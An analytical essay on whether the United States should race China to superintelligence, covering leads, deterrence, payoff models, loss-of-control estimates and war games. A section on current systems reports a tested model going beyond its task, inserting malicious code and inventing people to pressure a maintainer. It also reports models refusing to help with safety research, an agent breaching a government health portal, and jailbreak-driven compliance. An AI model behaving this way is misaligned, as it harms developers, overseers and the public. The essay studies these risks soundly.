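A leader finds it hard to pull away if its rivals can copy its work. One way to copy a model is distillation, or training another model on its outputs. SCSP repeats Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million of them to Alibaba, all within about six weeks. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. SCSP also cautions that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that benchmark scores can't separate those from the effects of copying. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*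 that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

A rival that stole a model would close the gap at once if it had the computers and skill to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they couldn't reach four or five with a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft and wanted the laboratories locked down. But Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

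The present gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States held back. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a part that rests on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from American sources. Those sources include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models. If America slowed down, much of what China gets from them would stop improving.

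Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops completely. If China kept up its present pace, it would catch up after seven months and be seven months ahead after 14. If half of China's progress came from American sources and that half stopped, those times would double to 14 and 28 months. Existing American models would remain useful, though, so China would probably slow down more gradually. Amodei has proposed a slowdown no longer than the lead, which would at worst leave the two countries level. Under these assumptions, an American government would have a year or two to notice that restraint was going badly, unless AI progress suddenly accelerated.

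### Turning months into decades

A short lead is frightening because AI that can do research speeds up the leader's work before its rival's. If research goes ten times as fast, a state with a seven-month lead makes 70 months, or nearly six years, of ordinary progress before its rival gets the same tools.

That is well short of the 20 to 30 years that separated the coalition from Iraq. The table shows how much faster research would have to go for various leads to equal that gap. The calculation assumes Aschenbrenner's comparison holds, but it is not his own.

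| Lead over the rival | Speed-up needed for a 20-year advantage | Speed-up needed for a 30-year advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60 times | 90 times |
| 7 months | 34 times | 51 times |
| 12 months | 20 times | 30 times |
| 24 months | 10 times | 15 times |

If a century of progress took a decade, a tenfold speed-up, a state would need a lead of two or three years to dominate its rival, which fits Aschenbrenner's main estimate. He also suggests that a few months might be enough, but that would require either a far larger speed-up or a shortcut. The shortcuts he mentions are hacking that disables an enemy's armed forces and small drones that threaten its leaders with instant death.

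Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI may already be in the early stages of speeding up its own development, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors. tilmanr and Schaeffer link to a November 2026 assessment by METR, an AI evaluation group, of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic's research, and conclude that powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had thought. Rendall and his co-authors also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks.

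AI can do most of the work of research without making it dozens of times faster. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go ten times as fast. For research to go 50 times as fast, AI would have to do 98% of the work instantly. Some of the remaining work is running experiments, which need computing power, and new weapons also have to be built and tested.

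AI's reliance on computing power is reassuring for an American government considering restraint. Anthropic argues that a country with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms, and that this turns an advantage in computing into a lasting lead. If that is true, China would struggle to gain a dominant lead. If the United States stopped training more powerful models, it would still own most of the chips and could start again.

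Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that dominance might require a lead of many capability levels. Racing advocates tend to assume that AI at some level would dominate everything weaker, including AI just one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that diminishing returns make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it, though they concede that this could change if each new system found much better ways to train the next.

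### Inventing AI and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe published a study of electricity and AI in 2023. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, the history of earlier general-purpose technologies makes it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Such a technology brings power as it spreads through a country's economy and armed forces, which takes time. Armies also need large numbers of weapons, which software alone can't supply. Katzke and Futerman draw on the same study to argue that if AI advances gradually, a state can remain competitive without being at the forefront.

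Software spreads faster than electricity did, because installing a better model on an existing drone doesn't require rewiring a factory. Anthropic says that a government could deploy a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks, and that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Superintelligence might also design the factories and robots that would make weapons, but people would have to build the first of those factories at human speed. China could probably do that sooner than the United States because it has so many robots. A lead in software may therefore be less decisive for the United States than the same lead would be for China.

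Anthropic's bad scenario is an example of Ding and Dafoe's argument, because in it China gains ground by adopting slightly worse models more quickly. If adoption matters this much, the United States could hold back from superintelligence and still compete by putting existing AI to work. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that trying to keep a general technological advantage doesn't require racing to superintelligence.

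### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to domination. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still not think victory worth losing a major city. To dominate the United States, a rival with superintelligence would have to be able to stop nearly every American warhead and be confident of that in advance.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to dominate a rival. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers on land. Millions of mouse-sized drones could creep up on nuclear forces and sabotage them, and factories could make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders reportedly intercepted. But at that rate, about three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through,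 and each could destroy a city.

The same arithmetic applies to finding and destroying the weapons before they are launched. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each submarine or launcher, and each attempt is independent, it has a 60% chance of destroying all of them when there are ten and an 8% chance when there are 50. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one of 50.

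A rival could get round this problem by attacking the command system, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think fast autonomous weapons might knock out command systems, and Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis not knowing that hackers had already compromised its defences. But AI could also strengthen those defences. A state that feared losing its commanders could also let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. This would restore some of the deterrent but make accidental war more likely.

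According to Rendall and his co-authors, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. They also cite James Johnson, a writer on AI and nuclear strategy, for the point that AI may make some nuclear weapons easier to protect. But they think people trying to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

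Fearon and Aschenbrenner are both making predictions about machines that don't exist, but a lead of a few months looks too short for a rival to dominate. The attacker would have to build and place sensors, drones and interceptors across the world without provoking a response, while the defender used AI nearly as good to hide its forces. The danger is greater for a state that has held back for years and also let its defences fall behind. A state can hold back from building superintelligence without neglecting its defences, and the United States could keep using the AI it has to protect its submarines and command systems.

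A state that saw its deterrent slipping away could also attack the rival's AI project before the deterrent was gone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage or a missile strike could halt work at a data centre almost immediately, and that nobody can currently prevent either reliably. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They question whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, though they think one might if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The option to attack early reduces the risk of domination but increases the risk of war. Even a groundless fear of being disarmed could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

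### Four kinds of defeat

"Losing to China" covers several outcomes, some much worse than others. The mildest is influence. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the world, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Coercion is worse, because the United States would have to give in to threats, perhaps over Taiwan. Conquest is worse still, because Americans would no longer govern themselves. The worst outcome is permanent totalitarian rule, in which nobody could ever overthrow the conquerors.

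The evidence that China would do these things is also weaker for the worse ones. Anthropic points to surveillance in Xinjiang, censorship, hacking of foreign governments and the export of surveillance technology. These show that the Chinese government will use AI to repress its own citizens and spy on other countries, but they are much weaker evidence that it would try to govern Americans. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends and allows that it might leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want to depend on that. Rendall and colleagues think it isn't yet obvious that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

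L, the payoff of living under a dominant rival, is an average over these outcomes. The table gives two officials the same invented values but different probabilities. As in the earlier examples, winning is worth 1 and extinction −10.

| Outcome | Value | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | −0.2 | 60% | 45% |
| Coercion | −1 | 25% | 25% |
| Conquest | −5 | 10% | 10% |
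| Permanent totalitarian rule | −10 | 5% | 20% |
| **Average (L)** | | **−1.4** | **−2.8** |

In Papenhausen's model, if the chance of losing control is 20%, the first official should favour holding back when the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same, and the second when the rival is at least 56% likely to. Conquest and permanent rule make up nearly three-quarters of the first official's expected loss, although their combined chance is only 15%. So most of the disagreement about L concerns two unlikely outcomes about which there is very little evidence.

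### When subjugation counts as extinction

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States accepts a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence to avoid a 20% chance that China would build one. The 20% covers both China dominating and China losing control of its superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman count as equally bad.

Suppose instead that subjugation is less bad than extinction. The 10% chance of extinction from building must then be weighed against a 20% chance of a usually milder outcome from holding back. If China, like the United States, had a 10% chance of losing control, building would be the better choice only if subjugation were at least 44% as bad as extinction. An official who thought it a tenth as bad would expect building to do more than two and a half times as much harm as holding back.

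The next table gives the break-even point for other cases. It keeps the American risk at 10% and, like the original example, excludes the benefits of winning. "Always build" means building is better even if subjugation would do no harm.

| Chance that China builds if the US does not | China's risk of losing control: 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 16% | 11% | Always build |
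| 100% | 5% | 0% | Always build |

No longer equating subjugation with extinction makes the most difference when the rival may well not build. If China is certain to build and is as likely as the United States to lose control, the risk of extinction is 10% either way. The risks then cancel, as in Tan's argument, and any dislike of subjugation favours building. The bottom row also assumes that the United States could be sure of finishing first and that its superintelligence would stop the Chinese one from doing any harm, neither of which is guaranteed in an even race.

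Theorists who assume that states put their own survival first tend to rank subjugation alongside extinction as the worst outcome, since a conquered state no longer exists as an independent power. But its people still exist, and most of them would presumably prefer that to extinction, as Compton thought even of life under Nazi rule. The comparison is closest for permanent totalitarian rule, which, like extinction, could never be put right. It is hardest to defend for influence and coercion, which states have survived many times.

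Officials may still equate defeat with catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials accepting a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Chinese officials could reason the same way. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has written of using AI for "robust military superiority" and of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese leader who took this seriously might well see an American victory as the end of his state. A government that fears defeat this much needs much more assurance about its rival before it holds back, so American talk of dominance makes Chinese restraint harder to get.

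### Winning abroad and losing at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race might end American democracy, which is the usual reason for preferring an American victory. A superintelligence that could overwhelm other countries' armies could also overwhelm the rest of the United States. Whoever controlled it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would find a coup far easier than anyone does today. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, whose fear of permanent dictatorship applies to domestic dictators as well as foreign ones.

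A superintelligence might have safeguards, but Katzke and Futerman suggest that these would require it to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Designing such a system and agreeing on its principles would take time and public debate, but a race is fast and secret. They doubt that democratic institutions could constrain something so powerful even if there were no race.

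This lowers W, the value of winning. Suppose losing is worth −1, and there is a one in four chance that an American victory would lead to a dictatorship at home that is just as bad as losing. W then falls from 1 to 0.5. If catastrophe is worth −10 and the chance of losing control is 20%, the required confidence in the rival's restraint drops from 40% to 27%. W would fall less if a home-grown dictatorship would be milder than a foreign one. If it would be equally bad and certain to follow, there would be no reason to race, since winning would be worth no more than losing.

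## Whether a racing rival would lose control, and who would be harmed

People who fear that China will win the race to superintelligence usually assume that China would keep control of what it built. If a hurried rival is more likely to lose control of it than keep it, a state that holds back has less reason to fear domination and more reason to fear an accident it did nothing to cause.

### What the claim means

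The claim that a racer is more likely to fail than to win means that q, the chance of losing control once superintelligence exists, is above 50%.

Most arguments against racing don't need q to be that high. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once q passes about 9%. Roussel and colleagues assume a q of only 15% for a state that races. An official who believes China would probably keep control could therefore still want an agreement.

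As q rises, a state gives up steadily less by holding back, because its rival is less likely to win, and there is no abrupt change at 50% here either. Suppose again that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −10, and that a catastrophe would strike everyone. If a second racer adds nothing to the danger, holding back lowers the state's expected payoff by 0.9 when q is 10%, 0.5 when it is 50% and 0.1 when it is 90%. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing is therefore still slightly better even at 90%, but a smaller added danger would reverse this. For restraint to be the better choice, joining the race would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by more than nine percentage points when q is 10%, five when it is 50% and one when it is 90%.

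The claim also needs a time frame. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first very capable AI might behave well and a later, more powerful one might not. A government with a 5% chance of losing control each year would more likely than not lose it within 14 years. The state that held back might therefore be dominated by its rival for years before the rival lost control and catastrophe followed.

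### Why a fast race is harder to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, it would also be unusually hard to control. To dominate the world, it would have to beat every army and every other advanced AI of its time, along with any coalition of states that used them. They think this is likely only if the leader's AI improves extremely fast, perhaps by automating the research that produces its successors. If it improved slowly, rivals would have time to intervene or catch up. But when AI improves that fast, control methods that work on one generation may fail on a system that is orders of magnitude more capable, and developers would have very little time to find new ones.

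Katzke and Futerman say that they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they end their discussion by calling the probability high. Their argument supports only the claim that a state is more likely to lose control if its AI improves fast enough to dominate than if it improves slowly, which could mean a 15% chance instead of 5%.

Even if a racing state is much more likely to lose control when AI improves fast, its overall chance of losing control can still be below 50%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI improves fast enough to bring a decisive advantage, and that the state would then have an 80% chance of losing control. If AI improves more slowly, that chance is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.3 × 80% plus 0.7 × 10%, or 31%. Someone who is certain that AI will improve fast, as some advocates of racing seem to be, would have to put the overall chance at 80%.

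The link affects how much a state loses by holding back, because the futures in which a rival could dominate are also the ones in which it is most likely to lose control of its AI. Suppose losing the race is worth −5 if AI improves fast and −0.2 if it improves slowly, and winning is worth 1 in both cases. If an official put the average value of losing (−1.64) and the average risk (31%) into Papenhausen's formula, they would conclude that holding back loses the state 0.91. The correct figure is 0.56, which comes from working out each case separately and then averaging. These numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make because strategists who study Chinese domination and researchers who study AI accidents tend to write separately.

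Racing also leaves less time for safety research at every stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI stays within the range of capabilities they know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, and ordinary AI research moves AI closer to its limit. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it in their work before a more capable one arrives. Competition also draws people and computers away from safety research.

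Advocates of racing reply that safety research needs advanced AI, because results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones and strong systems could do much of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind expects AI to help people supervise other AI. If safety research sped up as much as everything else, speed alone would do little harm. But a racing government would have to use its best AI for safety research while a rival was catching up, and somebody would still have to check the AI's work.

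*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that concern for safety would affect the race too little to matter. If that is true of America, it is presumably true of China, and a racing state has less reason to skip precautions than the models assume. But precautions that barely affect the race may not be enough. A state may also need to stop for months when a test goes badly, and a government in a close race would be reluctant to do that.

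How much haste matters depends on how hard control is. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, reproduces a chart by his colleague Chris Olah that ranks possible levels of difficulty from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. Even a careless racer would probably succeed if superintelligence is like the steam engine, which engineers made safe by trial and error, while even a careful developer would fail if control is impossible. Haste matters most between these two cases, where a large and patient effort would succeed and a hurried one would not. It is therefore inconsistent to think both that trial and error will probably be enough and that a racer will probably fail.

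### What experts have estimated

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2025, reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% for the chance of this happening because people could not control AI. The second question covers only one way the first outcome could happen, so its answer should have been lower, which suggests that respondents' views were not very settled.

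Roussel and colleagues also mention an earlier survey in which respondents put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%, but "bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe.

Some individuals give higher figures. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable estimate, and in April 2024 he said that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. In 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar worries (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

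| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| The same survey | 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | Median 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | "Existential threat" | More than 50% |
| Anthropic researcher | 2026 | AI kills everyone | More than 10% |

None of these figures estimates q for a hurried rival, because they include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence and don't separate careful builders from careless ones. They also mostly concern extinction or something close to it, but a government could lose control of an AI and regain it after great damage.

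Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI and an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence. The average risk if it is built is then 10/80, or 12.5%. If the builder is racing in half of the futures where it is built, a racing builder's risk is at most 25%, and only that high if careful builders never fail. The risk could be 50% only if the researcher expected racing in at most a quarter of those futures. But many researchers presumably expect a race already and have allowed for it in their answers.

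The survey therefore does not support the claim that a racer is more likely to fail than to win. It does not refute the claim either, because publishing machine-learning papers does not qualify anyone to predict how a superintelligence would behave, and the survey answers are three years old.

Bensinger and colleagues do make the claim, in a stronger form. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about AI for many years, they say that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They argue that such a system would very likely pursue its own goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the system would be capable enough for this to be lethal. The argument depends little on haste, so if they are right, a careful American project that used today's methods would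 probably lose control, as would China. Winning the race would then benefit no one, but a state that held back would still need to persuade its rival to stop.

### What current systems show

Tests of existing AI have had mixed results. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards off when the model went beyond its task. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar behaviour in other companies'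 models.

Alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend) does seem to work in part. Most of the institute's runs went as planned. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed case in which any of four leading models, working as coding assistants, sabotaged safety research. Two of the models often refused to help with the research, which is inconvenient but better than secretly sabotaging it. Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned", though he is very worried about future ones.

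Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

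Good behaviour in weak systems is therefore little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. Anthropic lists as one limit of its analysis that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger. A developer moving gradually could watch for such a change and stop, but in Katzke and Futerman's fast race the change might come between one model and the next. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

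### How careful Chinese and American developers are

If Chinese laboratories were much more careless than American ones, q might be higher for China than the surveys suggest. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, grades companies on their safety practices. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Among Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−. Meta and xAI, both American, also got a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme dangers, including loss of control.

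These grades probably favor the American companies a little, because they depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves. The institute acknowledged in its July 2025 edition that Chinese companies are less used to publishing such information, and that they need voluntary rules less because they already work under binding ones. But outsiders can't easily find mistakes at a company that publishes little.

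Tests of the models show a wider gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But this measures how well a model resists misuse by people. Even a model that refuses every criminal request could escape from its developers, and complying with such requests doesn't mean a model is trying to escape.

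American companies are also under pressure to cut corners. Critics of Anthropic say the third version of its safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the company needed more flexibility. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety culture is relatively strong but still inadequate.

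China may be a more careful competitor than the racing argument assumes. If Rendall and colleagues are right that it isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence, its government has less reason to take chances. Chinese official guidance on AI has listed loss of control as a concern since 2024. Beijing can also order a company to stop more easily than Washington can. But officials in a secretive system may be slow to report bad news, and the government can also force a project ahead over its engineers' objections.

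The case for holding back depends heavily on whether the danger comes from racing or from China in particular. Suppose China had a 60% chance of losing control. If an American project in the same race would run the same risk, holding back would leave the United States only 0.4 worse off with the payoffs used above. If the American project had a 10% risk, holding back would leave it 3.15 worse off, nearly eight times as much, because an American victory would often prevent a Chinese disaster. The claim that a rival would probably lose control therefore favours restraint only if one's own project would be similarly dangerous or would make the rival more reckless. People who think China is uniquely careless have a reason to race. The grades and test results don't show a gap as large as 10% against 60%, and the gaps they do show aren't in the ability to control a superintelligence.

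A state that holds back could also make its rival safer by publishing its safety research. China would have strong reason to use methods that kept its own AI under control, as long as they didn't slow it down much. If shared research cut China's risk from 20% to 10%, the sucker's payoff would improve from −2.8 to −1.9. But sharing would also help China win, so a state that considered domination as bad as extinction would gain nothing. Some safety methods also make models more useful, and sharing those could speed up the race.

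### Accidents that stay at home and accidents that spread

A rival's failure harms the state that held back only if the damage reaches that state, and in many cases it would not. An AI might ruin its developer's research, wreck a data centre or cause a blackout in one region. Similarly, the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is known to have killed only Soviet citizens.

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within months, and the wind spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until instruments at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout two days later. Britain restricted the movement of sheep from some contaminated farms until 2012. Austria had voted in 1978 not to open its only nuclear power plant, which removed the risk of an accident there, but it was still among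 the countries outside the Soviet Union that received the most fallout. The worst damage, however, was in Soviet Ukraine, Belarus and Russia.

AI can cross a border more easily than fallout can, and with less chance of being noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australia is not competing to build superintelligence, and the agent came from a company in an allied country. A rival government might take much longer than three months to admit to a similar breach, or never admit to it.

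The earlier examples considered catastrophes that struck either everyone or only the country that caused them. Chernobyl and the Medicare breach fall between these two cases. Suppose the other state suffers harm equal to a fixed share of the builder's. If the share is small, a state that builds its own superintelligence takes on a danger it could mostly have avoided. The table shows how small the share must be for holding back to be the better choice even against a rival that is certain to race. It uses the same payoffs as before (1, −1 and −10) and assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the total risk.

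| Chance of losing control (q) | Hold back if the share that spreads is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | Racing is better at any share |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% |

If a racer is as likely to fail as to win, a high q makes restraint attractive even when as much as three-quarters of the harm would spread to the state that held back. But if nearly all of it would spread, restraint offers no protection, because the state would suffer much the same catastrophe whether or not it raced.

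If a rival lost control of a superintelligence, nearly all of the harm would probably reach other countries too. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a system more capable than national armies would leave all of humanity extremely vulnerable, including the state that built it. If a controlled Chinese superintelligence could overpower the United States, an uncontrolled one probably could too, and it might be even harder to resist. American nuclear weapons could make a Chinese victory in the race bearable by deterring China's government, which has cities to lose. They could be useless against an escaped AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries, because it might have nothing an enemy could threaten.

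An AI that was dangerous but well short of superintelligence could cause an accident more like Chernobyl. It might shut down hospitals or banks in several countries before anyone stopped it. Such an accident is much more likely to happen soon than one caused by superintelligence, and it would do the most damage to states with weak computer security, whether or not they were building advanced AI.

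### Defence against a rival's escaped AI

One objection to restraint is that a state might need its own superintelligence to protect itself from somebody else's. If a Chinese system escaped, an American one still under control might detect it, shut it out of computer networks and work out what it was planning. A state that had held back would have no comparable system.

However, building a superintelligence as a defence risks a second escape. Suppose the United States and China both build superintelligence and run the same risk of losing control. Without the American system, every Chinese escape is a catastrophe. With it, a controlled American system can respond to some Chinese escapes, but in just as many cases the American system escapes while the Chinese one is still under control. If both escape, there is no defence. The second superintelligence therefore makes the world safer only if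 a controlled system would stop an escaped one more than half the time.

That result holds whatever q is. It also holds if the two systems tend to fail for the same reasons, though a second system then makes less difference, whether it helps or harms. If each system independently has a 20% chance of escaping and a defender succeeds 80% of the time, adding the second system cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 20% to about 10%. If the defender succeeds 30% of the time, the chance rises to 26%. If competitive haste raised each system's chance of escaping from 20% to 30%, a defender would have to succeed about 74% of the time to keep the overall chance at 20%.

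Nobody knows whether a controlled superintelligence would do that well. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for example by making it easier to invent new biological weapons. An escaped system might need to succeed only once, and it could act without anyone's permission. The defending system would have a government's factories, laboratories and armed forces, and probably many more computers. But it would also have to be trustworthy, and officials who had just watched a rival lose control of its AI would need a good reason to let their own act freely.

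The objection has more force against a state that stops using advanced AI altogether. A state that held back from superintelligence could keep using today's models to find and fix security flaws, and could run them on the computers it would otherwise need for training larger models. In the British incident, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside a secure environment. These ordinary precautions were enough, but UK AISI warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and that human vigilance might not stop a more capable agent.

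Better AI would help most against rival systems that are too capable for human reviewers and older models to stop, but not so capable that every defence would fail. The longer a state holds back while its rival races, the more likely it is to face such a system with inadequate tools. This risk is small for a short pause, but a state planning a long one would need to keep its defences close to the frontier, perhaps by continuing to develop narrower AI for computer security and detecting new diseases.

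The state that held back might also get help from the rival. A government that had lost control of a superintelligence would be in as much danger as everyone else, and would want other countries to disconnect its systems or shut down the data centres where copies were running. But it could only ask in time if it knew what had happened and was willing to say so. The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident for two days, even though the accident was impossible to hide.

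## Simulation games, laboratory experiments and opinion polls

Game theorists can work out how sure a state should be that its rival will hold back before it does the same, but people facing that choice may not follow the theory. Researchers have watched people make similar choices in role-playing games about AI and in laboratory stag hunts played for money. Pollsters have asked the public whether AI development should slow down.

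### Acting out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a board game about competition between states and AI companies. Usually four teams play, some as governments such as China and the United States and others as companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), and a shortened version takes about three.

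*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements that then came under strain, and racing tended to destabilise the simulated world. These patterns are facilitators' observations, which are weaker evidence than a count of how the games ended. A game's designers and facilitators also decide how much a lead is worth and how easily an AI escapes, so when racing ends badly, the result partly reflects their beliefs.

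Two tabletop exercises in the AI Futures series are more directly about holding back, because each made a different country the cautious one. In one, the American government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, but the AIs won easily while the American laboratories and the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to in real life.

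The cautious China failed because it had nothing to offer. The United States had more computing power and more allies, and didn't much care about the risk of an AI takeover. Even Brazil, an economic partner of China, wouldn't back the Chinese proposal for fear of offending Washington. When America proposed the pause, by contrast, China knew that the alternative was probably an American victory, so it was glad to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In the second game, China therefore got the sucker's payoff through a catastrophe it had tried to prevent rather than through American domination. In Papenhausen's model, the state that is likely to lose gives up little by holding back, but the exercise suggests that its restraint may not achieve much either.

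Two games are very little evidence, though, and chance affected the results, because the person playing the AIs drew their goals at random from a set that included harmless ones. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one person involved thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. Above all, the script made one government cautious from the start, so the games explored what might follow from restraint and can't show whether a government would choose it.

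In the game with the cautious China, players destroyed data centres with non-nuclear missiles, wiping out much of the world's computing power. This is relevant to the idea that a state could attack a rival's AI project before it was too late. The attacks made Taiwan even more important, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained.

### Advising the president

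RAND's exercises, like the problem of the sucker's payoff, start with a rival that is already racing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario. The participants play senior officials who must advise the American president on what to do. They first learn from the intelligence agencies that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for the government's support.

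The participants disagreed about what to do, largely because they judged the possible outcomes differently. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Participants also took risky options more seriously if they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Some of these options would have helped American AI but made a crisis with China more dangerous.

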